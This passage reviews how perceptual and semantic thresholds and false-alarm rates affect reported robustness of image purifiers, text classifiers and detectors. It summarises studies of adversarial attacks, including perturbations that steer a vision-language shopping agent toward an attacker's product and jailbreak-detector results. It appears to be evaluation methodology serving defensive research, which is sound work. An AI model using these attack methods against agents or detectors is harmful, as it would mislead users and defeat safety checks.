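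Four neighbouring pixels on a plain grey wall all have brightness 100. One change brightens them all by 16 steps, to 116. Another moves them alternately up and down by 8 steps, to 108, 92, 108 and 92. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows the alternating change but forbids the brightening, which is twice as large. After the brightening, the four pixels are still equal, so a filter that detects edges or texture responds much as before. The alternating change adds stripes, which many filters respond to. LPIPS will therefore usually be smaller for the brightening. The same applies to other low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the image.

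LPIPS is somewhat sensitive to brightness. *CLE Diffusion* (2023), a paper on brightening dark photographs, reports that LPIPS varied by up to 0.15 as average brightness went from 0.18 to 0.69 on a 0–1 scale, or about 130 of 255 steps. If LPIPS rose evenly with the shift, a limit of 0.05 would allow a brightness shift of about 20 to 40 steps. This estimate is rough, but it is well above the 8 steps that the pixel limit allows.

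Small image shifts also affect LPIPS less than older measures. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) describes a test in which researchers shifted 64 × 64 images by two pixels, assuming that people's judgements would hardly change. Agreement with people about whether two images look different fell by about 18 points for two older measures, and by 7 and 3 points for two versions of LPIPS.

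LPIPS still matches human vision only in some respects. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Mantiuk, 2025) tested 34 measures against known properties of eyesight. LPIPS predicted masking, which is people's tendency to overlook a change in a busy texture that they would see on a plain surface. But the measures generally failed to predict contrast constancy, which is people's tendency to see equal contrasts as about equally strong in coarse and fine patterns, once the patterns are clearly visible. A smooth change and pixel noise with the same LPIPS value may therefore not look equally strong.

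### DiffPure at an LPIPS limit of 0.05

The attack that Kassis and colleagues used makes smooth changes by blending pixels with their neighbours, and rejects any result whose LPIPS distance from the original exceeds 0.05. The table gives DiffPure's majority-vote robustness, with the number of runs per vote in brackets. The pixel limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Pixel limit | LPIPS limit of 0.05 |
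|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | – | 2.73% (128) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 39.45% (10), 47.72% (128) | 3.13% (128) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | 0% (8) |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 29.69% (8) | 0% (8) |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 32.81% (8) | 0% (8) |

The guided purifier GDMP kept at most one image in 256 under the LPIPS limit.

The paper's main text gives 39.45% as the CIFAR-10 result under the pixel limit. That figure comes from ten runs, but the LPIPS test used 128, so the LPIPS result of 3.13% should be compared with the 128-run pixel-limit result of 47.72%. The drop is then about 45 points instead of 36. Kassis and colleagues give no error bars, but 3.13% of 256 images is eight images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 6%, so chance can't explain the drop.

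However, the attack changed along with the limit. The pixel tests used AutoAttack, which changes pixels individually, and the LPIPS tests used the smooth attack. Running the smooth attack under the pixel limit, and an ordinary pixel attack under the LPIPS limit, would show how much the attack and the limit each contributed to the difference in results.

Smooth changes can be expected to survive purification because independent noise partly cancels when averaged over many pixels. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, which hides a change of 8 steps in a single pixel. Averaged over a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 5 steps (41/√64), so a shift of 8 steps across the whole block stands out. An attacker under the pixel limit can also shift a whole block, but by no more than 8 steps, whereas LPIPS does not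 cap the change to individual pixels. Kassis and colleagues likewise argue that the noise easily masks abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, while low-frequency changes can be larger and resist the randomness.

### Where the limit of 0.05 comes from

Kassis and colleagues warn that a loose perceptual limit understates robustness because it counts visibly altered images as successful attacks. They chose LPIPS partly because earlier work had supplied thresholds, and they say this work proved that a threshold of 0.05 guarantees imperceptible changes. They cite two papers for this claim. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024), two of the same three researchers, attacked the hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated images. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) altered images so that reverse image searches no longer found the originals.

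Hao and colleagues write that two images still look similar when LPIPS is around 0.1, and they illustrate this with two photographs. A mushroom at 0.030 has almost no visible changes, while a bird at 0.097 has more, which they call acceptable. This makes 0.05 a plausible limit for images that should look similar, but it does not guarantee that changes will be invisible, because an image can look similar to the original and still be visibly altered. Their images were also 224 or 299 pixels wide, compared with 32 for CIFAR-10. LPIPS values depend on the network that supplies the features, so a limit set with one version may be looser or stricter with another.

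It would be better to calibrate perceptual limits using human judgements. *MAME* (2025) used participants' responses to find how far an image could be altered before the difference became visible. It altered features from different layers of a neural network, then measured the images at the threshold of visibility with LPIPS and other measures. People were less sensitive to changes in low-level features, and the LPIPS values at the threshold varied with the kind of change. No single value is therefore likely to mark the limit of visibility for every attack. A limit for smooth changes to CIFAR-10 images should come from testing people on that kind of change in those images.

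Even that might not be enough if the people are shown only ordinary distortions such as blur. LPIPS is a neural network, and an attack that uses its gradients to stay below the limit can find changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, say that LPIPS correlates poorly with human perception, while Hao and colleagues prefer it because it mimics perception better than older measures. Both can be right, since the older measures match perception even less well.

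Kassis and colleagues rejected the StAdv attack because of how its results looked. StAdv, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them, also defeated every purifier under the majority vote, but it visibly ruined ImageNet photographs. They considered the damage unnoticeable on CIFAR-10 because such small images are blurry anyway. Resolution affected what they regarded as visible, yet they used the same limit of 0.05 for both datasets.

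If the smooth changes are visible at 0.05, the attack is not stealthy, but it is still valid wherever the true label is unchanged.

### A weak defence or a different threat model

Both explanations have some support. DiffPure is already weak under the pixel limit, where it fails on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images even with 128 runs per vote. The LPIPS result suggests that much of its remaining robustness depends on the kind of change the attacker makes. This matters because DiffPure's appeal is that it doesn't have to be trained against a particular attack. Nie and colleagues, who developed DiffPure, tested it against StAdv, which has no pixel limit, so they can't easily say that such attacks are out of scope.

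However, the result is poor evidence that purification is worse than other defences, because defences can't be ranked at a limit where they all score close to zero. Kassis and colleagues also ran the smooth attack on an adversarially trained classifier, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, and robust accuracy was 0.78%.

Testing a range of LPIPS limits would help with both problems. DiffPure with the larger CIFAR-10 classifier scores 92.19% by majority vote with no attack, and 3.13% under attack at a limit of 0.05. If most of the drop occurs below 0.01, the doubts about 0.05 hardly matter. If the score is still 80% at 0.04, a slightly stricter limit would reverse the conclusion. Testing limits above 0.05 would add little, because only eight images are still classified correctly at that point. An attack that finds the smallest successful LPIPS distance for each image would give the whole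 curve of accuracy against the limit. The evaluator could also plot the share of people who notice the change at each distance alongside it.

Räber and colleagues ran a small sweep of this kind with pixel limits. Their purifiers compress and reconstruct each image. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet for two compression models, each in the version that produces the most realistic images.

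| Purifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

MRIC leads at the smallest budget (4/255), MRIC and CRDR are level at 8/255, and CRDR leads at the largest budget. The researchers tested MRIC against only one kind of attack but CRDR against the most effective of several, so MRIC's lead is less certain than CRDR's.

### Purifiers for AI agents at two pixel budgets

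*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purifiers on images that AI agents read. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both pictures and text, to answer questions about writing in photographs and to pick a requested product from five on a shop page. The study limits perturbations in the maximum norm to 8/255 in an "imperceptible" tier and 64/255 in a "perceptible" tier. These tiers are defined by pixel budget rather than measured visibility. To check that the larger perturbations preserve the true label, Lin and colleagues had two annotators classify product photos, and the annotators were at least as accurate on 200 perturbed photos as on 100 clean ones.

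DC-4 purifies images in four denoising steps, adding extra noise where the model's attention is strongest. DC-4⁺ also adds more noise elsewhere. SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs, and DiffCAP adds noise until a stopping rule based on image features is met. JPEG compression is an alternative that takes little compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% intervals. In the first two results columns, the attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence.

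| Defence | Photographs, 8/255 | Shop pages, 64/255 | Shop pages, 64/255, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 [16.1, 29.9] | – | – |
| DC-4 | 87.6 [82.0, 92.6] | 87.5 [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5 [45.0, 70.0] |
| DC-4⁺ | – | 89.2 [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8 [70.8, 90.0] |
| SSNI | 84.7 [78.6, 90.5] | 56.7 [43.3, 68.3] | 30.0 [10.0, 50.0] |
| DiffCAP | 60.6 [52.1, 68.8] | 30.0 [18.3, 41.7] | 10.0 [0.0, 25.0] |
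| JPEG, quality 20 | 57.1 [48.7, 65.6] | 48.3 [35.0, 60.0] | – |
| JPEG, quality 60 | – | 40.0 [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3 [1.7, 16.7] |

The results cover 126 photographs and 60 shop pages, but the last column uses only 20 pages for SSNI and DiffCAP. On those 20 pages, SSNI scored 45.0 [25.0, 65.0] and DiffCAP scored 25.0 [10.0, 45.0] against the attacker who did not know the defence.

DC-4 and SSNI are almost level at 8/255 but 31 points apart at 64/255. The budget may not be the only cause, because the task also changed. The attacker could alter the whole photograph in one task, but only one product picture on a shop page in the other. JPEG and blur defences on shop pages give the closest comparison within one task, although the attack still changed along with the budget. These defences kept 95.0% to 96.7% accuracy under an earlier attack at 8/255, and 28.3% to 31.7% at 64/255 against perturbations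 built to survive a website's compression and resizing.

SSNI did poorly because its noise estimate for the product picture rose by only about 1% when the researchers added a smooth perturbation. The estimator apparently treats such a change as ordinary image content. A fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy scored 18.3 points higher [8.3, 30.0].

However, smooth perturbations were not always the most durable. Without a defence, they made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages, but on only 2 of 60 after the pictures were shrunk, compressed and enlarged again, as a website might do. DC-4 left a median of 91% of their energy (the sum of squared changes) in the product picture, yet the agent chose correctly on most pages. These perturbations were designed without knowledge of the purifier, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who accounts for the purifier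 when designing them, as in Kassis and colleagues' test.

DC-4⁺ does 23 points better than DC-4 when the attacker knows the defence, but the two are within two points of each other when the attacker doesn't. However, DC-4⁺ loses slightly more clean accuracy, 5.3 points [1.5, 9.3] against 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5].

The scores against an informed attacker are upper bounds, and it is hard to tell how far they are above the true values. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy with DC-4 fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. But DC-4 scored just 57.5% on all 60 pages, so either those 20 pages were unusually easy or the check used a weaker version of the attack. In a separate test of different budgets on ten pages, DC-4 scored 70% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. Ten pages are too few for a reliable curve, and the test included no budgets between 24/255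 and 128/255, although the perceptible tier uses 64/255.

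## Similarity thresholds in word-substitution tests of text classifiers

Text has no natural counterpart to the ε used for images. An image can be changed imperceptibly, but a reader who compares two versions of a text will notice even a single replaced character. Counting edits doesn't help much either, because changing one word may preserve the meaning or reverse it.

Tests of text classifiers often use word-substitution attacks, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. The result counts only if it passes some automatic checks. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the possible requirements into four kinds: keeping the meaning, adding no grammatical errors, staying close to the original spelling, and looking unaltered to a reader. Which of these matter depends on the attacker. For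 example, a pirated document may not need to look unaltered, because the people who download it may know that someone has altered it and not care.

### Minimum scores in place of a maximum distance

To check meaning, evaluators compare vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from how people use a word, and a sentence encoder produces a similar list for a whole sentence. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

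$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2cos, so setting a minimum similarity also sets a maximum distance. A minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows up to about 0.45. But the vectors are learned, and two sentences with opposite meanings can have vectors that are close together.

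TextFooler, an attack that many of these studies use, requires a similarity of at least 0.5 for each replaced word and 0.878 for the sentence. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) shows that the sentence check can miss a reversal of meaning. With TextFooler's sentence encoder, "This movie is so good" scores 0.90 against "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 against "This movie is so tasty". Both pass at 0.878, and no threshold would reject "bad" while accepting "tasty". Herel and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's training, which relies heavily on context, because "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts.

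TextFooler's word check would probably stop that swap, because it uses vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. Other changes pass both checks. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. Many readers would agree with the new answer, but the change still counted as a successful attack.

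Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance. A stricter threshold therefore tends to remove real synonyms while keeping changes like "recommend" to "recommends".

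Grammar checkers miss many of these errors. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form in 1,039 news items, but LanguageTool, a common checker, flagged only 0.97 errors per item.

### Thresholds reset to match human ratings

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one, beside its original, to ten online workers. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed a minimum average of 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an older method, averaged 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

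They then reset the thresholds in two stages. They first set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, based on workers' ratings of word pairs. With that fixed, they generated 100 examples at each of five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where the average rating reached "agree". They also added LanguageTool and switched to a different sentence encoder. The two encoders' scores may not be comparable, so the rise in the sentence threshold from 0.878 to 0.98 does not purely reflect a stricter limit.

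The target was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to classification. The IMDB and MR datasets contain film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other.

| Dataset | Rating before | Rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after | After, without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
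| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, although the Yelp examples were still rated slightly below 4. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop. Removing only the sentence threshold raised success to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

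The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers told real from altered MR reviews with 69.2% accuracy before the change and 58.8% after it; guessing would give 50%. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a larger survey covering nine attacks and 378 participants, reports that people identified 60.3% of adversarial texts as computer-altered.

The new success rates could be too high or too low. An average of 4 still lets through some examples that change the meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people would accept. Chiang and Lee add that many of the surviving examples only put a verb in the wrong form. But small changes of form can expose real failures. When one of the surviving attacks changes "Skip the film"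 to "Skip the films", BERT's prediction switches from negative to positive.

Thresholds also affect which attack looks best. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack required a word similarity of at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 for TextFooler. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits on MR, GeneticAttack's had the higher success rate, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. With 1,000 texts, the gap under the strict limits could easily be due to chance. GeneticAttack's search also needed more than 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's with the loose limits and about 160 times as many with the strict ones.

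### Separating the threshold from the defence

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence-similarity threshold hardly restricted the attack. TextFooler replaces one word at a time, and its code compared each new version with the previous version instead of the original. The threshold of 0.878 allows an angle of about 29 degrees at each replacement, so three replacements could in principle turn the sentence vector by 86 degrees, reducing its similarity to the original to 0.07. On AG News, a dataset of news items on four topics, dropping the sentence check raised attack success only from about 85% to 89%.

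Comparing every version with the original text, at the same similarity threshold of 0.878, reduced the attack's success rate to 24.95%. The same model, with a clean accuracy of 94.57%, therefore had a robust accuracy of roughly 14% under the first check and 71% under the second.

They also tested a defence based on data augmentation. During training, it replaced up to 40% of the words in each text with random neighbours from the word vectors, and the model learned from both versions. The table gives TextFooler's success rate.

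| Sentence check and model | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Against previous version, undefended | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Against previous version, augmented | 52.37% | 29.79% |
| Against original, undefended | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| Against original, augmented | 16.11% | 13.74% |

The drop in attack success rate attributed to each change depends on which is applied first. On AG News, the corrected check lowers the rate by 60 percentage points if applied first and 36 if applied second, while augmentation lowers it by 33 if first and 9 if second. The proportions vary less with the order. The corrected check removes about 70% of the successful attacks in either order, and augmentation removes 35% to 38%. On Yelp, the check removes 46% to 54% and augmentation removes 67% to 72%. Most of the fall from 84.99% to 16.11% on AG News therefore came from correcting the measurement, whereas on Yelp the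 defence, augmentation, contributed more.

Hauser and colleagues report attack success rates below 5% after adding a further step that combines the model's outputs for eight randomly reworded copies of the text. That figure is less convincing because they applied the step only after the attack had finished, so the attack never had to overcome it.

### Whom loose and strict thresholds favour

Loose thresholds help a researcher who is proposing an attack, because success rates above 80% look impressive. They also give a defence more room to show an improvement, because they make the undefended model look weak. Strict thresholds make the undefended model look more robust, and may hide real failures if they reject substitutions that people would accept.

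Hauser and colleagues' results at five settings show how similarity thresholds affect a defence. The first column gives the minimum word and sentence similarity, and the other columns give attack success.

| Word / sentence minimum | AG News, undefended | AG News, augmented | Yelp, undefended | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / none | 88.79% | 55.58% | 91.40% | 38.46% |
| 0.5 / 0.88 | 24.95% | 16.11% | 49.22% | 13.74% |
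| 0.7 / 0.85 | 22.52% | 10.79% | 42.59% | 10.34% |
| 0.7 / 0.90 | 11.63% | 7.12% | 25.18% | 7.78% |
| 0.8 / 0.90 | 7.51% | 4.50% | 11.09% | 2.87% |

The benefit of augmentation shrinks from 33 points to 3 on AG News and from 53 points to 8 on Yelp. However, the defence stops a similar share of attacks throughout, 35% to 52% on AG News and 58% to 76% on Yelp, so it evidently does more than remove crude substitutions. Hauser and colleagues did help the defence by matching its word threshold to the attack's at every setting and drawing replacements from the same word vectors.

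A defence that stops only meaning-changing substitutions could still score best under a loose similarity threshold. Suppose an attack under such a threshold breaks 80 of 100 texts, 60 of them only through meaning-changing substitutions and 20 through valid ones. Defence A blocks the meaning-changing substitutions on 50 of the 60 texts and does nothing else. Defence B blocks the valid substitutions on 15 of the 20 texts, but meaning-changing ones still break those 15. Under the loose threshold, the attack succeeds on 30% of texts against A and 80% against B. If the test allows only valid substitutions, the attack succeeds on 20% against A and 5% against B.

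The main benchmark of text defences from this period can't show whether real rankings reverse like this, because it never varied the similarity threshold. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested eleven defences with the same limits, which makes the defences comparable with one another. They set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.84, allowed up to 50 candidate replacements per word, and capped queries at 50 times the length of the text. An attack could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, whose reviews are much longer.

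The limits also seem loose. Li and colleagues set the number of candidates at the point where adding more hardly strengthened the attacks, without using human ratings. TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of the AG News texts it tried against undefended BERT. That is close to the 84.99% that Hauser and colleagues measured with the faulty check and far from the 24.95% they measured with the corrected one. The 30% cap probably excluded little, because TextFooler changes about 9 of the 39 words (23%) in an average news item.

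FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors, was the best defence against TextFooler on AG News. Its robust accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 19.1% for undefended BERT. But it came seventh of eleven under BERT-Attack, which takes replacements from a language model's predictions. RanMASK, which classifies many copies of a text with random words hidden, came first. The ranking can therefore change with the kind of substitution. In Hauser and colleagues' survey, people judged that only 7% of BERT-Attack's replacements preserved the meaning, compared with 24% of TextFooler's, although Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack with tighter limits than those behind the 7%.

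Two other settings made particular defences look more robust than they were. The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. SAFER classifies many copies of the text in which words are randomly replaced with synonyms, and DNE and ASCC train on regions around each word's synonyms.

| Defence | Benchmark setting | Defender has the attack's synonym list | Majority vote over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
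| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 78.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | – |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | – |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | – | 47.9% |

In the benchmark setting, SAFER sums the model's scores over the copies and ties for fifth place. With a majority vote, it would beat FreeLB++ by 27 points. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the attack, which relies on small changes in the scores and gets little guidance from votes alone. They recommend using summed scores and separate synonym lists to compare defences.

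### Language models as similarity scorers

Some recent studies use a language model to check whether two texts have the same meaning. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B to score similarity from 1 to 10 in tests of spam, hate-speech, toxicity and fake-news classification. They justify the change with two sentences calling a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", which the older sentence encoder scored 0.82 and GPT-4o scored 1 out of 10.

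Llama-3-70B gave scores of 1 or 2 to dissimilar pairs and at least 6 to similar ones, with no scores in between, so the researchers set its threshold at 6. For GPT-4o, they chose 7 because the examples seemed better at that threshold. Morris and colleagues had instead used outside raters to choose their thresholds.

| Task | GPT-4o, minimum 5 | GPT-4o, minimum 7 | Llama-3-70B, minimum 5 | Llama-3-70B, minimum 7 |
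|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
| Fake news | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

Attack success on SMS spam with Llama-3-70B fell by 22 points across the thresholds, although Sultana and colleagues describe these success rates as consistent. Smaller differences are weak evidence of a real change, because each task has only about 100 texts. For toxic comments with GPT-4o at a similarity threshold of 7, they report 69% success in this comparison and 75% in their main results.

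A high similarity score also didn't guarantee that the original label still applied. The researchers inspected the altered texts and found that hateful and toxic ones had often become less aggressive. In one tweet, "this person" had replaced an insult. A classifier that no longer calls such a tweet offensive may be right, but the test counts its answer as an error. Some altered spam messages kept only fragments of the original and still received high scores from Llama-3-70B. In the main tests, the same model wrote the altered text, classified it and scored its similarity, so a weakness in that model could affect all three steps.

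Other studies have checked their similarity scorers against human judgement. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which tests safety classifiers on paraphrases, used 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5. It set the cut-off at a rating of 4, which means very similar with minor differences. Those pairs are ordinary sentences, though, and an attack may produce stranger ones.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a more direct check. Two people judged 150 examples from several attack methods, using the same instructions as the language-model judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. On whether the meaning was the same, kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. The model agreed with each person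 about as well as they agreed with each other, but the two people disagreed fairly often.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters when an attack can keep trying new rewordings until the judge wrongly accepts one, as with repeated attempts against a purifier. People therefore need to check the examples the attack selects, as well as a sample of ordinary paraphrases.

### Keeping the meaning or keeping the label

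Robust accuracy requires only that the original label still be correct after the substitution. In most tasks, this is a weaker condition than preserving meaning, since a restaurant review can lose several details and still be a complaint. It is occasionally stronger, as in Morris and colleagues' example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

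The share of successful attacks that count as valid depends heavily on which condition the evaluator checks:

| Question | Attacks | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Did every single replacement preserve the meaning? | TextFooler | about 4% |
| Do the two texts have a similar meaning? | TextFooler | 8% to 43%, depending on the dataset |
| What is the sentiment of the altered text? | Five other attacks | 63% to 91% gave the original label |

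Hauser and colleagues estimated the first figure from the share of individual replacements that people accepted (24% for TextFooler). They assumed that replacements in the same text are independent, which gives a text with three of them a 1.4% chance of being valid. If some texts are easier to reword than others, the true share is higher. For example, if people accepted 48% of replacements in half of the texts and none in the rest, 5.5% of texts with three replacements would be valid.

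The second row comes from Herel and colleagues, who had five annotators rate whole pairs of texts. After they removed the examples that annotators thought had changed the meaning, TextFooler's reported success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5% on film reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp.

For the last row, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, asked ten volunteers to label altered film reviews, 50 for each attack and dataset. They also had GPT-4o label the altered texts. The two averages were within about four points of each other for every attack, although the volunteers saw texts from attacks with a larger query budget. Similar averages don't show that GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed about individual texts.

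Checking whether an altered text keeps its original label requires no similarity threshold. On short film reviews, Guo and colleagues' attack succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of texts, and GPT-4o gave 66.2% of the altered texts their original label. About 60% of the attacks therefore both fooled BERT and kept the label. The true share is probably a little higher, because GPT-4o mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered reviews. An altered text can also keep its label without being good English. On AG News, GPT-4o gave the original topic to 87% of the altered items from the same attack but rated only 16% as fully understandable.

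## Detectors and the false-alarm rate at which they are scored

A detector only has to reject altered pictures, which seems easier than classifying them correctly, such as recognising that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But a detector may also reject unaltered pictures, so its reported robustness depends on how many of these false alarms the evaluator allows and whether they count against it.

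### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and reject every input that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

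Evaluators usually reduce this curve to one number. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of clean inputs rejected. Evaluators can also fix the false-alarm rate, often at 1% or 5%, and report the share of attacks caught.

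Which detector looks better can depend on which of these numbers is used. Suppose two detectors each score 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs. Detector A scores 60 of the attacked inputs above every clean one, and the other 40 have scores spread evenly among the clean ones. Detector B gives its highest scores to 25 clean inputs, then ranks all 100 attacked inputs above the remaining 75 clean ones.

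| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Equal error rate (lower is better) | 29% | 25% |
| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | 60% | 0% |

Detector A has the larger area under the ROC curve and catches more attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while B has the lower equal error rate. If B had misplaced only 15 clean inputs, its area would be 0.85, higher than A's, but it would still catch no attacks at that false-alarm rate. A is the better choice for a service that can reject only 1% of its customers' inputs. B is better if the service can reject a quarter of them, because it then catches every attack.

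### Real detectors at low false-alarm rates

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal among detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce material it would normally refuse. Both detectors in the table use the internal activity of Llama-3. MTK compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same examples. The figures are averages over twelve families of jailbreak.

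| Detector | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

The 1% threshold depends on only about ten of roughly 1,000 calibration prompts, so the last column is less certain than the others, but a 24-point gap is large. Detection can also change abruptly with the threshold. On another model, Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

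Low false-alarm rates matter most when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean inputs the evaluator uses to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to reject 5% of a curated set of instructions, MTK rejected 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

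The equal error rate hides this problem because evaluators set its threshold using the test set's labels. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector of fake speech on recordings from outside its usual benchmark. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, but with the threshold carried over from the benchmark, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech while accepting only 0.3% of the fakes.

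Speech researchers have partly moved away from the equal error rate. *t-DCF* (2018) argued that it suits telephone banking poorly because few callers are attackers. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a large public challenge, replaced it as the main measure with a cost that weights each kind of error by its harm and by how common attacks are. This can change rankings. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), the model with the lowest cost was outside the top ten on equal error rate. The main score in *ASVspoof 5* still uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost, chosen after the results are known, but the challenge also reports the cost at a threshold fixed in advance.

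### Scoring rejection and accuracy together

Even a useless detector can make a classifier look more robust. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 100 attacked images right, and a detector rejects half of all inputs at random, clean or attacked. If the evaluator counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence, robust accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

Leaving rejected inputs out of the count can also raise reported accuracy. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) reports that an adversarially trained model correctly classified 82.67% of all clean images, but 87.39% of those left after it rejected the low-confidence ones.

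One remedy is to cap the false-alarm rate. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They don't report the area under the curve, because they consider it unacceptable to reject a significant fraction of these images.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that counts both kinds of failure. Written as an accuracy, with ⊥ for "rejected", it is

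$$\text{RA}_{\text{det}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and }\ f(x_i+\delta)\in\{y_i,\bot\}\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

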